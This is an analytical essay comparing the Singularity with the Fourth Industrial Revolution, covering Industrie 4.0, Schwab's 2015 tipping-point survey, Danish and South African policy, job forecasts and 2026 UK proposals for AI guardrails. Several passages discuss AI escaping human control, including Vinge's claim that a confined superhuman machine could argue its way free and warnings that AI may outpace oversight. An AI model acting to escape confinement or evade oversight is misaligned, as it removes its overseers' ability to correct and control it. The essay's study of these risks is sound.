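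Kurzweil replies that his forecasts come from data on computing. The futurist George Dvorsky gave a different answer when a magazine article called the Singularity a matter of faith. In *Is It Time to Give Up on the Singularity?*, a debate with the writer Ramez Naam, he defended science fiction as a way of anticipating real developments and maintained that technology could escape human understanding and control. Geraci's pattern fits Kurzweil's promise of immortality but fits Good and Chalmers poorly, because neither promises salvation and their arguments would be just as strong if the outcome were human extinction.

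In 2024, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres grouped Singularitarianism with transhumanism, Extropianism, effective altruism and three other movements under the acronym TESCREAL. They argue that these movements share members, funders and roots in twentieth-century eugenics, and that together they drive the race to build AGI. In Fisher and Severini's summary, Gebru and Torres see the enthusiasm for AGI as an ideology friendly to authoritarianism. The movements do share members, as the history of the Extropian list shows, but the grouping puts Yudkowsky, who wants companies to stop building superintelligence, together with the people who are building it. Gebru and Torres also argue, independently of this history, that engineers cannot properly test a system for safety if it is supposed to do everything, so they should build systems with defined purposes.

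James O'Sullivan, who works on digital culture, argued in the magazine *Noema* in December 2025 that talk of superintelligence is a claim to authority. In his view, if people believe that a few companies understand what is coming, those companies gain a say in how governments prepare for it, and present harms seem minor by comparison. Current Affairs' *The Singularity Prophets* (2020) had given a clear example of such talk from Thiel, who said that people spend too much time thinking about climate change and too little about AI. The magazine objected that he was not referring to the ways people already use AI to spy on and manipulate others.

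One reply to all of these readings is that where an idea comes from, or whom it serves, does not settle whether it is true. Georges Lemaître, who proposed that the universe had expanded from a single "primeval atom", was a Catholic priest, and some physicists disliked the theory because it sounded like Genesis. Astronomers later accepted it because of evidence such as the faint radiation left over from the early universe. Motives are also easy to find on every side. The investor Marc Andreessen has accused people who warn about AI of wanting regulation that would protect their companies from competitors. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, who has as much to gain from AI enthusiasm as anyone, dismissed talk of the Singularity as "made up".

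Motives matter when a claim rests on someone's word. Outsiders cannot try the internal models that Altman says keep surprising him, so his position at OpenAI is a good reason to discount what he says about them. That reason does not apply to a proof that OpenAI has published in Lean, because anyone with a computer can run Lean's checker on it.

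## The Fourth Industrial Revolution and other framings written for policy

Governments planning for new technology have mostly used the language of industrial history rather than that of the Singularity. The Fourth Industrial Revolution is Klaus Schwab's name for the present merging of digital, physical and biological technologies, which he presents as a transition that institutions can steer. Schwab, a German engineer and economist, founded the World Economic Forum, which brings political leaders and company executives together each January in Davos, Switzerland. He popularized the phrase, but Slate's *The World Economic Forum Is Wrong* (2016) points out that Albert Carr had used it in 1940 for the arrival of modern communications.

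### Smart factories in Germany

The current version began in German manufacturing in 2011, when Henning Kagermann, Wolf-Dieter Lukas and Wolfgang Wahlster launched the name "Industrie 4.0" at the Hannover trade fair, numbering it like a software release. They wanted factories in which machines, parts and products exchange data. In such a "smart factory", each unfinished pump might carry a chip holding the customer's order. The machines would read the chip and adjust themselves, so a pump made to order would cost little more than one from a line set up to make thousands of identical pumps.

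The idea soon had official backing. A working group presented its proposals to Chancellor Angela Merkel at the fair on 8 April 2013, according to *Industrie 4.0*, a page by acatech, Germany's national academy of science and engineering. The next day, three industry associations founded a body to coordinate the work. The group's report, *Recommendations for implementing the strategic initiative INDUSTRIE 4.0* (acatech, 2013), describes four stages of industry: machines driven by water and steam, mass production with electricity, automation with electronics, and now networked production.

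Bitkom (2015), the one of the three associations that represents digital companies, forecast that Industrie 4.0 could add €78 billion a year to the output of six German industries by 2025. That would raise their combined value added from about €343 billion in 2013 to €422 billion, or by 1.7 per cent a year. But German industrial production was lower in 2025 than in 2018. Expensive energy and Chinese competition explain much of the fall, so it does not prove that smart factories failed, but any gains from them were too small to offset it.

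*The Vision of “Industrie 4.0” in the Making*, by the sociologist Sabine Pfeiffer, treats Industrie 4.0 as an agenda deliberately built by influential people. In her view, the project aims to preserve the existing economic order rather than create a new one. Its German backers openly wanted to keep the country's manufacturers competitive, which is consistent with her view.

### Schwab's case for a fourth revolution

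Schwab took the idea well beyond factories, first in an article for *Foreign Affairs* in December 2015 and then in a short book. The Forum made "Mastering the Fourth Industrial Revolution" its theme for Davos in January 2016. Fortune (2016) welcomed the change from themes like "Resilient Dynamism", which were usually too vague to mean anything. Schwab (2016), in *The Fourth Industrial Revolution*, gives this sequence:

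| Revolution | Dates | Main technologies |
|---|---|---|
| First | About 1760 to 1840 | Steam engines, railways, mechanical production |
| Second | Late 19th to early 20th century | Electricity, the assembly line, mass production |
| Third | From the 1960s | Semiconductors, mainframes, personal computers, the internet |
| Fourth | From about 2000 | Mobile internet, cheap sensors, AI, and their merging with physical and biological technologies |

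Schwab knew that some academics would put everything in the last row into the third revolution. He counted it as a fourth because of its speed, breadth and effect on whole systems.

Schwab writes that this revolution is moving at an exponential pace, while the earlier ones moved at a linear pace. This misdescribes the earlier revolutions. Soft Machines, a blog by the physicist Richard Jones, cites measurements by John Lienhard that show exponential improvement in the efficiency of steam engines between about 1750 and 1850, and in the accuracy of mechanical clocks between 1400 and 1900. Schwab could have argued instead that the yearly percentage improvement is now much higher, which is true of computer chips.

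He also writes that the spindle took almost 120 years to spread outside Europe, while the internet spread across the globe in less than a decade. But he notes that 4 billion people, more than half of humanity, still had no internet access, so the internet took much longer to reach most people than to reach most countries.

The argument from breadth is that advances in one field now drive advances in others. The first human genome took more than ten years and $2.7 billion to sequence. By 2016 a laboratory could sequence one in a few hours for less than $1,000, which would have been impossible without progress in computing. Schwab expected 3D printing and gene editing to combine to produce living tissue for transplants.

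To illustrate the effect on whole systems, he compares the three biggest companies in Detroit in 1990 with the three biggest in Silicon Valley in 2014. Their revenues were almost equal, at $250 billion and $247 billion, but the Detroit companies had 1.2 million employees and the Silicon Valley companies had 137,000, so revenue per employee was nearly nine times as high in Silicon Valley. Prices rose by about 80 per cent between the two dates, so the real ratio is closer to five. The Silicon Valley headcount also omits the workers who assemble phones and computers for outside contractors.

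Steam and electricity transformed whole economies, which is why historians call those periods revolutions. Schwab's third reason, a large effect on whole systems, could therefore show that a revolution is under way, but not that it is separate from the one that began in the 1960s. To show that it is separate, he has to rely on speed and breadth.

Schwab also wrote the book to influence policy. He worried that leaders understood too little of the changes under way, and that the world lacked a "consistent, positive and common narrative" about them. He feared a popular backlash without such a narrative.

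### The tipping points of 2025

For concrete predictions, Schwab drew on a survey from March 2015, in which a Forum council asked executives and experts in information technology when each of 21 "tipping points" would occur. It received 816 responses. The World Economic Forum's *Deep Shift* (2015) gives the share of respondents who expected each tipping point by 2025, and an average date. The average leaves out anyone who answered "never", so it reflects only the answers of those who expected the event to happen.

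Later accounts presented these opinions as firmer forecasts. Schwab wrote that respondents expected all 21 tipping points within ten years, although only 45 per cent expected one particular tipping point by 2025, and four others had average expected dates of 2026 or 2027. The publisher went further in its description of Schwab's book, writing that Forum data "predicts that by 2025 we will see" the first transplant of a 3D-printed liver.

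| Tipping point | Expected it by 2025 | Average date | Position at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of people have regular internet access | 79% | 2024 | About 74% were online |
| 10% of cars on US roads are driverless | 78% | 2026 | A few thousand robotaxis among nearly 300 million vehicles |
| First transplant of a 3D-printed liver | 76% | 2024 | Had not happened |
| 10% of world GDP is stored on blockchains | 58% | 2027 | Cryptocurrencies were worth roughly 3% of a year's world GDP |
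| First AI on a company's board of directors | 45% | 2026 | Happened, on a generous definition |

The internet forecast came closest. Only 43 per cent of people were online in 2015, so the rise was large, but the last people to connect tend to be the poorest and most remote. Blockchains, shared ledgers that no single organisation controls, also grew enormously from a tiny base. The blockchain target is odd, because GDP measures a year's production, which can't be stored on a blockchain or anywhere else.

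Simple arithmetic would have shown that the forecast for cars was unrealistic. Americans buy about 16 million new vehicles a year, so replacing a tenth of the fleet would take almost two years even if every new vehicle were driverless. To reach the target by the end of 2025, manufacturers would have had to sell only driverless vehicles from the start of 2024.

The World Economic Forum's press release *Robots in the Boardroom and Other Technology Tipping Points* (2015) took its title from the event that respondents thought least likely by 2025, an AI joining a corporate board. This was the only one of the five events to happen, and arguably it had happened before the press release came out. In 2014 Deep Knowledge Ventures, a Hong Kong investment firm, announced that it had put an algorithm called VITAL on its board, though the law did not recognise it as a director. In October 2025 Kazakhstan's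 sovereign wealth fund gave an AI system a vote on its board. Only one organisation has to be willing for this to happen, while driverless cars need millions of buyers, new insurance rules and regulators' consent. An AI on a board is also weak evidence of how much companies rely on AI.

The survey also left out the most important change in software of the following decade. Only two of the 21 tipping points were specifically about AI: the AI board member and the use of AI for 30 per cent of corporate audits. Nothing on the list resembled a system that converses, writes programs or proves theorems. The entry on AI and decision-making lists "Becoming incomprehensible" and "Existential threat to humanity" among the possible harms but explains neither.

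### How Denmark adopted the idea

The Forum wanted to help write rules as well as predict events. In 2017 it opened a Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution in San Francisco, and partner governments later set up their own centres, including in Japan and India. Staff at the centres draft model policies and test them with governments. Rwanda, for example, worked with the San Francisco centre on drone regulations that set a safety standard for each mission and let operators choose how to meet it. According to the World Economic Forum's *Fourth Industrial Revolution Book Calls for Urgent Upgrade* (2018), Schwab's next book calls for "systems leadership", in which leaders develop rules, values and infrastructure alongside new technology instead of afterwards.

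Denmark took up the idea early. In 2017 its prime minister, Lars Løkke Rasmussen, set up a Disruption Council to prepare the country. In Daily Maverick's *Fourth Industrial Revolution*, the researchers Jeremy Baskin and Kasper Schiølin describe the network around the council. Rob Nail, the head of Singularity University, flew in to advise Rasmussen. An opposition politician in the Forum's Young Global Leaders had launched a separate AI commission, made up mostly of business people. A former director of Uber led a government task force on disruption. Denmark also became a partner of the San Francisco centre and opened a nearby embassy to the technology industry.

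In *Vi forlænger vore hjerner med datamaskiner*, the historian Skov Andersen quotes the council's opening pamphlet, which mentions both "disruption" and "the fourth industrial revolution". Whatever people call the development, the pamphlet says, great changes are coming, and individuals, companies and society must respond. Skov Andersen finds the same reasoning among the Danes who founded the country's first futures-research institutes in the late 1960s. They told parliament that changes were becoming larger and more frequent, and wanted Denmark to adapt to a "post-industrial" society that they believed already existed in America. He argues that in both periods politicians treated the future as settled and debated only how to fit the country to it.

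Schiølin had made this criticism in a study of Denmark, *Revolutionary dreams* (2020). He calls the attitude "future essentialism", the belief that the future is fixed and that experts can discover it in advance. A government that believes this will ask how to prepare for driverless lorries, for example, rather than whether it wants them. Vicente and Dias-Trindade (2021), in *Reframing sociotechnical imaginaries*, apply the same concept to the Forum's version of the Fourth Industrial Revolution. *The Fourth Industrial Revolution Will Not Bring the Future We Want* (2021), an article in Technology and Society, likewise objects that calling the revolution inevitable leaves people without a choice.

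Schwab partly answers Schiølin's objection by writing that technology is not an outside force beyond human control and by rejecting the choice between accepting it and refusing it. Yet he also writes that momentous change is coming, "inevitably so", and that companies should now ask when disruption will reach them, not whether it will. These statements are compatible if the change is certain and only its benefits and harms are undecided. The objection still applies, because on that reading a society can choose how to live with a technology but not whether to adopt it.

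*The Need for Speed*, an analysis of official Danish papers on digitalisation from 2015 to 2020, finds that the idea of an inevitable future was prominent until mid-2018. After that, the papers paid more attention to non-economic values and began aiming to influence technology instead of adapting to it. The scandal over Cambridge Analytica's use of Facebook data and the European Union's new data protection law, which took effect shortly afterwards in May 2018, may both have contributed to this change.

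South Africa adopted almost the same programme, despite having far greater poverty and inequality. President Cyril Ramaphosa set up a 30-member commission whose founding note echoes Schwab's opening page about a change in "the way we live, work and relate to each other". Baskin and Schiølin blame this partly on the Forum's rankings. On one part of its index of readiness for future production, Denmark scored 7.20 and South Africa 5.02. The index draws heavily on surveys of executives and gives higher scores for rules that make hiring and firing easier, so a government can improve its score by giving executives what they want. *Repudiating the Fourth Industrial Revolution Discourse*, a study of national and intergovernmental strategies, finds that these strategies also favour business.

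### Whether a fourth revolution exists

Jeremy Rifkin, an American writer on economics, objected as soon as the Forum announced its 2016 theme. He argues in *The 2016 World Economic Forum Misfires with its Fourth Industrial Revolution Theme* that the third revolution is still going on. Digital technology turns pictures, sounds, physical processes and even living things into information, which people can then combine in networks, so the merging that Schwab calls new has been happening for decades. Rifkin attributes the speed and breadth of the change to these features of digital technology and to the steady fall in the cost of computing.

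This is a good reply to Schwab's example of gene sequencing, which became cheap largely because of better computers and chemistry that researchers had been improving since the 1970s. However, Rifkin was defending a rival scheme. He had published *The Third Industrial Revolution* in 2011 and had advised the European Union, the Chinese government and Merkel. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee instead count two machine ages, one that replaced muscle power and one that is replacing mental power.

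Ian Moll, an education researcher at the University of the Witwatersrand in Johannesburg, argues that the fourth revolution is a myth. For *Why there is no technological revolution, let alone a ‘Fourth Industrial Revolution’* (2023), he looked through more than 320 websites and about 150 journal articles to see which technologies people associate with the fourth revolution. He then traced the most common ones back to the third. AI research began in the 1950s, Frank Rosenblatt built an early neural network in 1957, and the first digitally programmed industrial robot started work in 1961. The internet of things, in which devices exchange data without human help, rests on a network that dates from 1969.

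Old origins are weak evidence against a revolution. Thomas Newcomen built a working steam engine in 1712, nearly fifty years before the first industrial revolution began, and Michael Faraday generated electricity from magnetism in 1831, decades before the second. By Moll's test, neither period would count as a revolution. Moll also submitted the article in December 2021, almost a year before the release of ChatGPT, so he could not consider the rapid spread of AI that followed.

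A better argument, from Moll's *Debunking the Myth of the Fourth Industrial Revolution* (2022), is that machines were only part of what made the first industrial revolution a revolution. British merchants had been buying cloth from families who spun and wove at home, but colonial markets grew until these families could not meet the demand. The merchants built factories, rural families lost their livelihoods and moved to the cities, and mills came to depend on cotton from plantations overseas. A fourth revolution should involve a comparable upheaval in how people work and who holds power, and Moll finds none. His conclusion still fits most working lives in 2026, though that could change if AI replaces workers on a large scale.

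The Danish pamphlet treated the dispute as one about words only, since everyone agrees that technology is changing quickly. Moll argues in *The Fourth Industrial Revolution* that the word "revolution" has political effects. A government that believes in an unprecedented revolution may spend money on preparing for it that would otherwise go to schools or electricity, and he argues that elites benefit from this. He is right that labels can influence spending, but to show that this one harmed South Africa, he would need to identify the money that was diverted and what it would have paid for.

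The Forum has since moved on to another label, the "Intelligent Age", which Schwab began to write about in 2024. The new label puts AI at the centre, whereas in 2016 AI was one item on a long list with 3D printing and new materials. The theme of Davos in January 2025 was "Collaboration for the Intelligent Age". Schwab stepped down as chair that April. The theme for January 2026, "A Spirit of Dialogue", did not mention technology, although one of the meeting's main questions was how to deploy innovation responsibly and at scale. The Forum's network of centres kept the name "Fourth Industrial Revolution".

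### Society 5.0 and AI as normal technology

Japan's government adopted Society 5.0 in a five-year science plan of January 2016. The number refers to types of society instead of industrial revolutions: hunting, farming, industrial, information, and then a "super-smart" society that joins the digital and physical worlds closely enough to serve each person's needs. The planners had Japan's ageing population in mind. Sensors might warn a doctor that an old person living alone is ill, and self-driving buses might serve villages that can no longer find drivers. Unlike Industrie 4.0, the plan starts from social problems and proposes technologies that might help. But it gives no way to tell whether Japan has become the ideal society it describes.

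In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the idea of a sudden break and compare AI with electricity and the internet. They consider AI important, but call it "normal" because they think people can keep control of it and that its effects will arrive over decades as organisations learn to use it.

Narayanan and Kapoor separate three processes that run at different speeds: researchers improve AI methods, companies turn the methods into products, and people change how they work to use the products. The third is usually the slowest. Factory owners, for example, gained little at first from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came some forty years after the first power stations, when owners had rebuilt their factories so that each machine had its own motor and stood where the work required it. Safety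 concerns slow adoption further. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a program for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, which did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases when hospitals used it.

"AI as Normal Technology" recommends that governments build resilience by strengthening defences against many kinds of misuse and accident, instead of trying to keep powerful AI in a few hands. This advice depends on the paper's forecast of slow change, because institutions need time to notice failures and correct them. The finding that AI raised programmers' coding activity far more than their software releases fits that forecast. The forecast applies less well to AI research itself, because a company can immediately use a model it has trained to help develop the next one, without waiting for hospitals, factories or regulators to adapt.

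## How the Singularity differs from the Fourth Industrial Revolution

When a company uses its newest AI model to help build the next one, a reader of Schwab might see a firm adapting early to new technology, while a reader of Vinge might see machines beginning to take over invention from people. The two readers could give a government different advice even if they agreed on the facts.

### The two ideas compared

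| Question | Technological Singularity | Fourth Industrial Revolution |
|---|---|---|
| What changes? | The kind of mind that makes discoveries and drives history | Industries, jobs and institutions, with people still in charge |
| What shape does the change have? | One break | The fourth in a numbered series, with room for a fifth |
| Is the past a guide? | Only up to the break | Yes, earlier revolutions suggest what to expect and how to respond |
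| What can people still do? | Influence how it begins | Steer it throughout with laws, training and investment |
| Whom do its proponents address? | At first engineers and science-fiction readers, now governments too | Ministers and company executives |
| What would show that it is wrong? | No superhuman intelligence by the predicted date | Hard to say, because nobody has set a test for the revolution as a whole |

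Most of the other differences in the table follow from the first row. In Schwab's account, people remain the inventors and decision-makers however much their tools change, so cheap sensors, 3D printing and new materials all count as part of the revolution. These technologies hardly matter to the Singularity unless they help someone build a superhuman mind. Vinge thought people could not use such a mind as a tool, any more than rabbits can use people.

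He compared the Singularity to the rise of humankind, so calling it a single break simplifies his view. The comparison gives the Singularity one precedent, and Hanson's jumps in economic growth would give it two. But humans were the newcomers in the first precedent. Even if chimpanzees could have studied the history of earlier apes, they would have learned nothing about what humans would do to their forests.

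Vinge did use the past to estimate when the break would come, relying largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. He describes a workshop in August 1992 where experts disagreed about how far hardware still had to go. Some put the largest computers within a factor of a thousand of the human brain's power. Others suspected that single neurons compute far more than most people believed, which could make the gap a factor of ten billion. If computing power doubled every year, closing the first gap would take ten years and closing the second 33. Vinge said that a levelling-off in hardware in the early 2000s would be a sign that the Singularity was not coming. Hardware did not level off then, and his deadline of 2030 has yet to pass.

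The Fourth Industrial Revolution has no such deadline. The experts whom the World Economic Forum surveyed in 2015 expected driverless cars and 3D-printed livers far too soon, but nobody had said how many missed tipping points would show that there was no revolution. The Singularity is therefore easier to refute, even though it is the more extravagant idea, at least when its proponents give dates. However, Sanders (2026) reports in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* that Altman calls AI "massively deflationary" and says GDP may fall even as life gets much better. If both soaring and shrinking output can count as success, growth statistics cannot show whether the predictions were right.

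Critics have accused proponents of both ideas of presenting one future as inevitable. Fisher and Severini note that in 1983 Vinge was more certain of the outcome than of the technical process that would lead to it. He said the process "cannot yet be predicted" but was "not important". By 1993 he had added his argument from competition. The accusation fits Bostrom less well, because he claimed only that a radical transformation is likely if technology keeps advancing and superintelligence is feasible.

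Arguments about both the Singularity and the Fourth Industrial Revolution appeal to competition, but they draw different conclusions from it. Vinge argued that competition makes bans useless. For a government like Denmark's, which Schiølin accused of treating the future as fixed, fear of falling behind makes rapid adoption look compulsory. A binding agreement among the competitors would weaken both arguments, but Vinge dismissed a similar possibility, writing that progress would continue even if every government understood the threat and was terrified of it.

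### What "exponential" means in each

Vinge described the Singularity as "an exponential runaway beyond any hope of control". The word "exponential" also appears in the World Economic Forum's planning documents. *AI, Talent Trends Define Four Futures of Work by 2030*, from Mexico Business News, summarises four scenarios that the Forum published in January 2026, including "Supercharged Progress", in which exponential AI breakthroughs transform industries. *Jobs and the Future of Work* (World Economic Forum, 2026) adds that workers in this scenario move quickly to new roles while social safety nets, ethics and governance lag behind, which suggests that governments should act quickly.

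That lesson makes sense if growth is exponential. Suppose a technology becomes twice as capable every year, and a government needs five years to draft a law and bring it into force. By then, the technology is 32 times as capable as it was when drafting began. If the government halves the delay, the factor falls to less than six. The government is always behind, but reform can reduce the factor, which otherwise stays constant as long as the doubling time does.

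The result is different under hyperbolic growth, where the technology's capability is inversely proportional to the time left before some fixed date (the general growth equation with φ = 2). For this case, the next table shows how many times more capable the technology becomes while the government prepares the law.

| Years left when the law takes effect | Five-year delay | Two-and-a-half-year delay |
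|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.25 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 6 | 3.5 |
| 0.1 | 51 | 26 |

For a long time, the government has an easier task than it would under exponential growth. Near the end, reforms that halve the delay only about halve the factor, which still grows without limit, so no fixed delay is short enough to keep it bounded.

Rapid growth alone does not produce a limit of understanding. Engineers who understand one chip can probably understand another that is a thousand times faster. In Vinge's account, the limit arises because the minds that invent are more intelligent than the humans who try to understand their inventions. Rapid growth in computing matters to him because it leads to superhuman minds, but a slower route to them would produce the same limit. In Schwab's account, growth is exponential throughout, and it matters because it puts pressure on laws, schools and firms.

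### The future of employment

In 1993 Vinge expected automation to take over "higher and higher level jobs" as the Singularity approached. Programs for algebra and engineering design had already relieved people of much routine work. He thought truly productive work was being left to a shrinking elite, and that old predictions of technological unemployment were finally coming true. To him, mass unemployment would matter mainly as a sign that machines were getting closer to doing their designers' work.

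The Forum treats employment as a problem to manage. It surveyed more than 1,500 large employers in 55 economies for *The Future of Jobs Report 2027* (World Economic Forum, 2026), published on 3 December. Respondents expect employers to create 217 million jobs and eliminate 128 million by 2032. The table compares these results with those of the *Future of Jobs Report 2025* (World Economic Forum, 2025).

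| | 2025 report, looking to 2030 | 2027 report, looking to 2032 |
|---|---|---|
| New jobs | 170 million | 217 million |
| Lost jobs | 92 million | 128 million |
| Net gain | 78 million | 89 million |
| Workers in every 100 who will need training | 59 | 64 |
| Of those, workers unlikely to get it | 11 | 14 |
| Share of core skills that will change | 39% | 40% |

Expected losses are 39 per cent higher than in the earlier report, probably mostly because the Forum counted more jobs, not because losses are accelerating. The percentages in the two reports imply that the Forum applied the first survey to about 1.2 billion jobs and the second to about 1.5 billion, which is less than half of the world's employment. As a share of those totals, expected losses rose only from about 8 per cent to about 9 per cent.

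Sriram Gutta, who heads the Forum's work on the economy and society, nevertheless called for wider access to training immediately, saying that technology is changing the labour market "at unprecedented speed" (Gibson, 2026, *One in seven will be left behind despite 89m net new jobs*). The Forum's own measure gives this claim little support, because the pace of skill change has levelled off, according to the report. The growing number of workers who will miss out on training is a better argument for urgency.

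Employers expect AI to create about 19 million jobs and eliminate about 18 million. The Forum puts the net gain at 0.4 million. Both estimates are uncertain, and if employers have underestimated the losses by 3 per cent, the gain becomes a loss. Employers expect much larger net gains from growing working-age populations (11.2 million) and from climate and energy trends (10.1 million).

Retraining works only if workers have other jobs to move into. The Forum has mapped the moves open to workers in declining jobs, and 44 per cent of the occupations most similar to a declining one are also in decline. Employers expect to need 11 million fewer cashiers, and the survey includes no similar job that they expect to grow. Employers also expect the number of web developers to fall by 22 per cent, but web developers have better options, such as becoming full-stack engineers, who build both the visible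 part of a website and the systems behind it.

Someone who accepts Vinge's argument would doubt that the second job is much safer than the first, because AI is improving quickly at all kinds of programming. Gibson reports that most employers expect training to take six months or longer to pay for itself. A nurse who trains for three years and then works for thirty recovers the cost many times over, but a developer who has to retrain every year or two may never recover it. The choice between the two framings therefore depends partly on whether automation reaches new jobs faster than people can learn them.

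The latest US figures show no clear sign of that. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, reports that employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when analysts had expected a gain of about 90,000. Unemployment still fell to 4.0 per cent because people left the labour force, which has shrunk by a million in a year. Even if AI had pushed out all of those million people and they all still wanted work, counting them as unemployed would raise the rate to only about 4.6 per cent.

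The details of the jobs report don't fit Vinge's account well either. Hotels, restaurants and other leisure businesses lost 31,000 jobs, though AI does little of their work. Manufacturers added 13,000, helped by investment in AI. Carl Weinberg, an economist at High Frequency Economics, called the report "awesomely strong" and argued that nearly everyone who wants a job has one. But wages rose by 3 per cent over the year while prices rose by 3.7 per cent, and employers who were short of workers would probably have offered more.

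Low unemployment is good evidence against mass technological unemployment now, but weaker evidence against Vinge's other claim, about who does the productive work. People can keep their jobs while machines do a growing share of the work in those jobs, and job counts would not show this until employers decided they no longer needed the people.

The two framings also lead to different expectations about the next few years. The Forum's employers expect clerical work to keep shrinking, farms, building sites and hospitals to hire millions, and AI to have little effect on the total number of jobs by 2032. Vinge's account implies that automation will move up from web developers to engineers, managers and researchers. AI specialist is the most useful occupation to watch, because employers expect it to be among the fastest-growing, while in Vinge's account automating it matters most. If the number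 of AI researchers fell while AI progress kept accelerating, that would be strong evidence for Vinge's view. A rise would be harder to interpret, since a company might hire more researchers even as its machines did most of the research.

### Two objections and the replies

Bostrom points out that total unpredictability would make preparation useless. A government that believed the future was unknowable would therefore have no reason to prefer one policy to another. Vinge offered a reply in 1993. He argued that nobody could prevent the Singularity, but wrote that people are the ones who start it and that "we have the freedom to establish initial conditions". He compared this to setting off an avalanche with a small push, and admitted that the right push may not be clear.

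The admission nearly defeats the reply, because choosing good initial conditions requires some idea of which ones lead to good results, and in a chaotic system a small push has a large effect that nobody can foresee. But the avalanche is a better comparison than Vinge made it. Ski patrols can't predict where each block of snow will land, but they can set off avalanches with explosives when nobody is underneath. Similarly, a government could try to influence when companies automate AI research, and what safeguards they have in place first, without knowing what superhuman machines would do.

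Vinge's paper also gives policy advice, though most of it is discouraging. He thought confining a superhuman machine would fail, because a mind that thinks a million times faster than its guards could spend years of its own time working out "helpful advice" that would set it free. He thought built-in rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less capable, so competition would favour the dangerous models. He had hoped that enhancing humans would be clearly safer than building AI, but concluded only that it might give people more options. Enhancement could create a "rather sinister elite", and a machine designed from scratch might be kinder than an enhanced human mind, which is descended from predators.

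Governments can act on the argument about rules. If safety makes a product less competitive, each company has a reason to skimp on safety, and a rule that binds all of them removes that reason. Governments already regulate pollution on the same basis. Vinge did not think such a rule could hold worldwide, but that is a political claim, and he had no special knowledge of politics.

The objection to the idea of a Fourth Industrial Revolution is that people who expect another revolution in a series will not notice something new. The World Economic Forum asks employers how many jobs they will create, how many they will eliminate and whom they will retrain. In doing so, it assumes that people will fill the new jobs. If machines could do both the old jobs and the new ones, employers might correctly forecast 217 million new roles, yet people might get very few of them. The survey also cannot test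 the Forum's most basic assumption. *The Future of Jobs Report 2025* (World Economic Forum, 2025) states as a "core tenet" that today's leaders can shape the future of work and that their decisions will determine how it turns out.

One reply is that people also feared permanent unemployment from power looms, assembly lines and computers, and employment eventually recovered each time, so a government that relied on precedent would have been right. This record supports the Forum as long as there is still some work that people do better or more cheaply than machines. It doesn't help predict whether such work is about to disappear, because some remained in every earlier case.

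The Forum also considers worse outcomes. In its "age of displacement" scenario, technology advances faster than workers can retrain, which leads to unemployment and social division. But even in this scenario, the inventors are human, and the harm is lost jobs and damaged institutions. None of the published summaries describes a future in which AI improves itself and companies lose control of it.

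A government can support training and unemployment insurance without choosing between the two framings, because both policies would help people in the years before a Singularity or in a world that never has one. The choice matters more when the framings lead to opposite policies, as they do on automating AI research. On the Forum's view, a country gains an advantage by automating research sooner, while on Vinge's, doing so brings forward an event that the country may not survive.

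### Singularity ideas in government

In 2026 some governments began to combine the two framings. On 30 November the UK Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, in ways that people could not fully understand or be sure of controlling. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) calls this a "tipping point", the term the Forum used in its 2015 survey, but Burnham meant something much closer to Good's intelligence explosion.

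*UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) quotes a letter from the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, warning that there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently acts as its developers intend. The institute also found no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would work on more capable systems. As evidence that AI was already helping to build AI, the institute reported that OpenAI valued its research agents' work in September at about twice what it paid its researchers, excluding shares.

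According to ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), Burnham told the committee that the institute believed AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. The institute did not say that a loss of control was certain. Burnham added that self-improvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". The institute's risk assessment comes from officials who test the systems and does not depend on any law of accelerating progress.

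Burnham's remedy comes from the institutional tradition. He wants the G20 countries to sign a "Manchester Compact" in November 2027, with four guardrails:

1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
2. Developers tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
4. AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

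Governments know how to write rules for disclosure and inspection because they already do so for aviation and medicines, but the first guardrail requires something that the institute says nobody knows how to guarantee. A treaty cannot provide the missing method. It could forbid companies to build certain systems until someone finds one, but the published outline does not include such a ban.

The compact would also have to overcome the competition that Vinge described. President Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president, and he has made winning the race against China a priority. The US counterpart of Burnham's institute, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, takes its name from the literature on the Singularity. Its budget is about $10 million a year, an eighth of the British institute's. Most of the leading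 AI companies are American, so a compact without the United States would not bind them at home.

The history of nuclear weapons gives some reason to doubt that competition always wins over restraint. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that as many as 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. In 2023 nine did, partly because of treaties and inspections. Uranium plants are easier to find than software, but the huge data centres used to train the most advanced AI models are also hard to hide.

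ANSI, which coordinates voluntary standards in the United States, defines the Singularity in *What Is the AI Singularity?* as the point at which AI surpasses human intelligence and can improve itself. The page acknowledges that no standard addresses this and recommends existing standards on managing AI risk. Those can help a company establish who is responsible for a system, but they were not designed for a system that produces its own successor. The page also describes today's AI as "narrow", which is a questionable description of models that prove theorems and write software.

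Altman, who in December described the world as on the eve of the Singularity, now also wants limits. Sanders reports that he said governments will need to cap AI's intelligence relative to that of humans, so that people can still follow events and "make good predictions about the future". As a "natural-born tech accelerationist", he found this hard to accept, but he was not very confident that full recursive self-improvement would go well. Vinge had treated the loss of foresight as something people would have to live with, whereas Altman proposes that AI should advance further only if people can keep that foresight.

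A limit of this kind needs a test, but nobody has a unit for measuring understanding. Regulators could instead require developers to predict what a model will be able to do before they train it. If the predictions kept failing, the developers would have to stop until they could explain why. This would directly measure how well developers can foresee a model's abilities, though only the abilities that someone had thought to test.

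Altman does not expect the limit to be permanent, because he thinks people will get smarter. He presumably expects AI to help, as Vinge did when he wrote about amplifying human intelligence. But people who relied on AI to understand AI would find it hard to tell whether they understood it better or the explanations had only become more persuasive.
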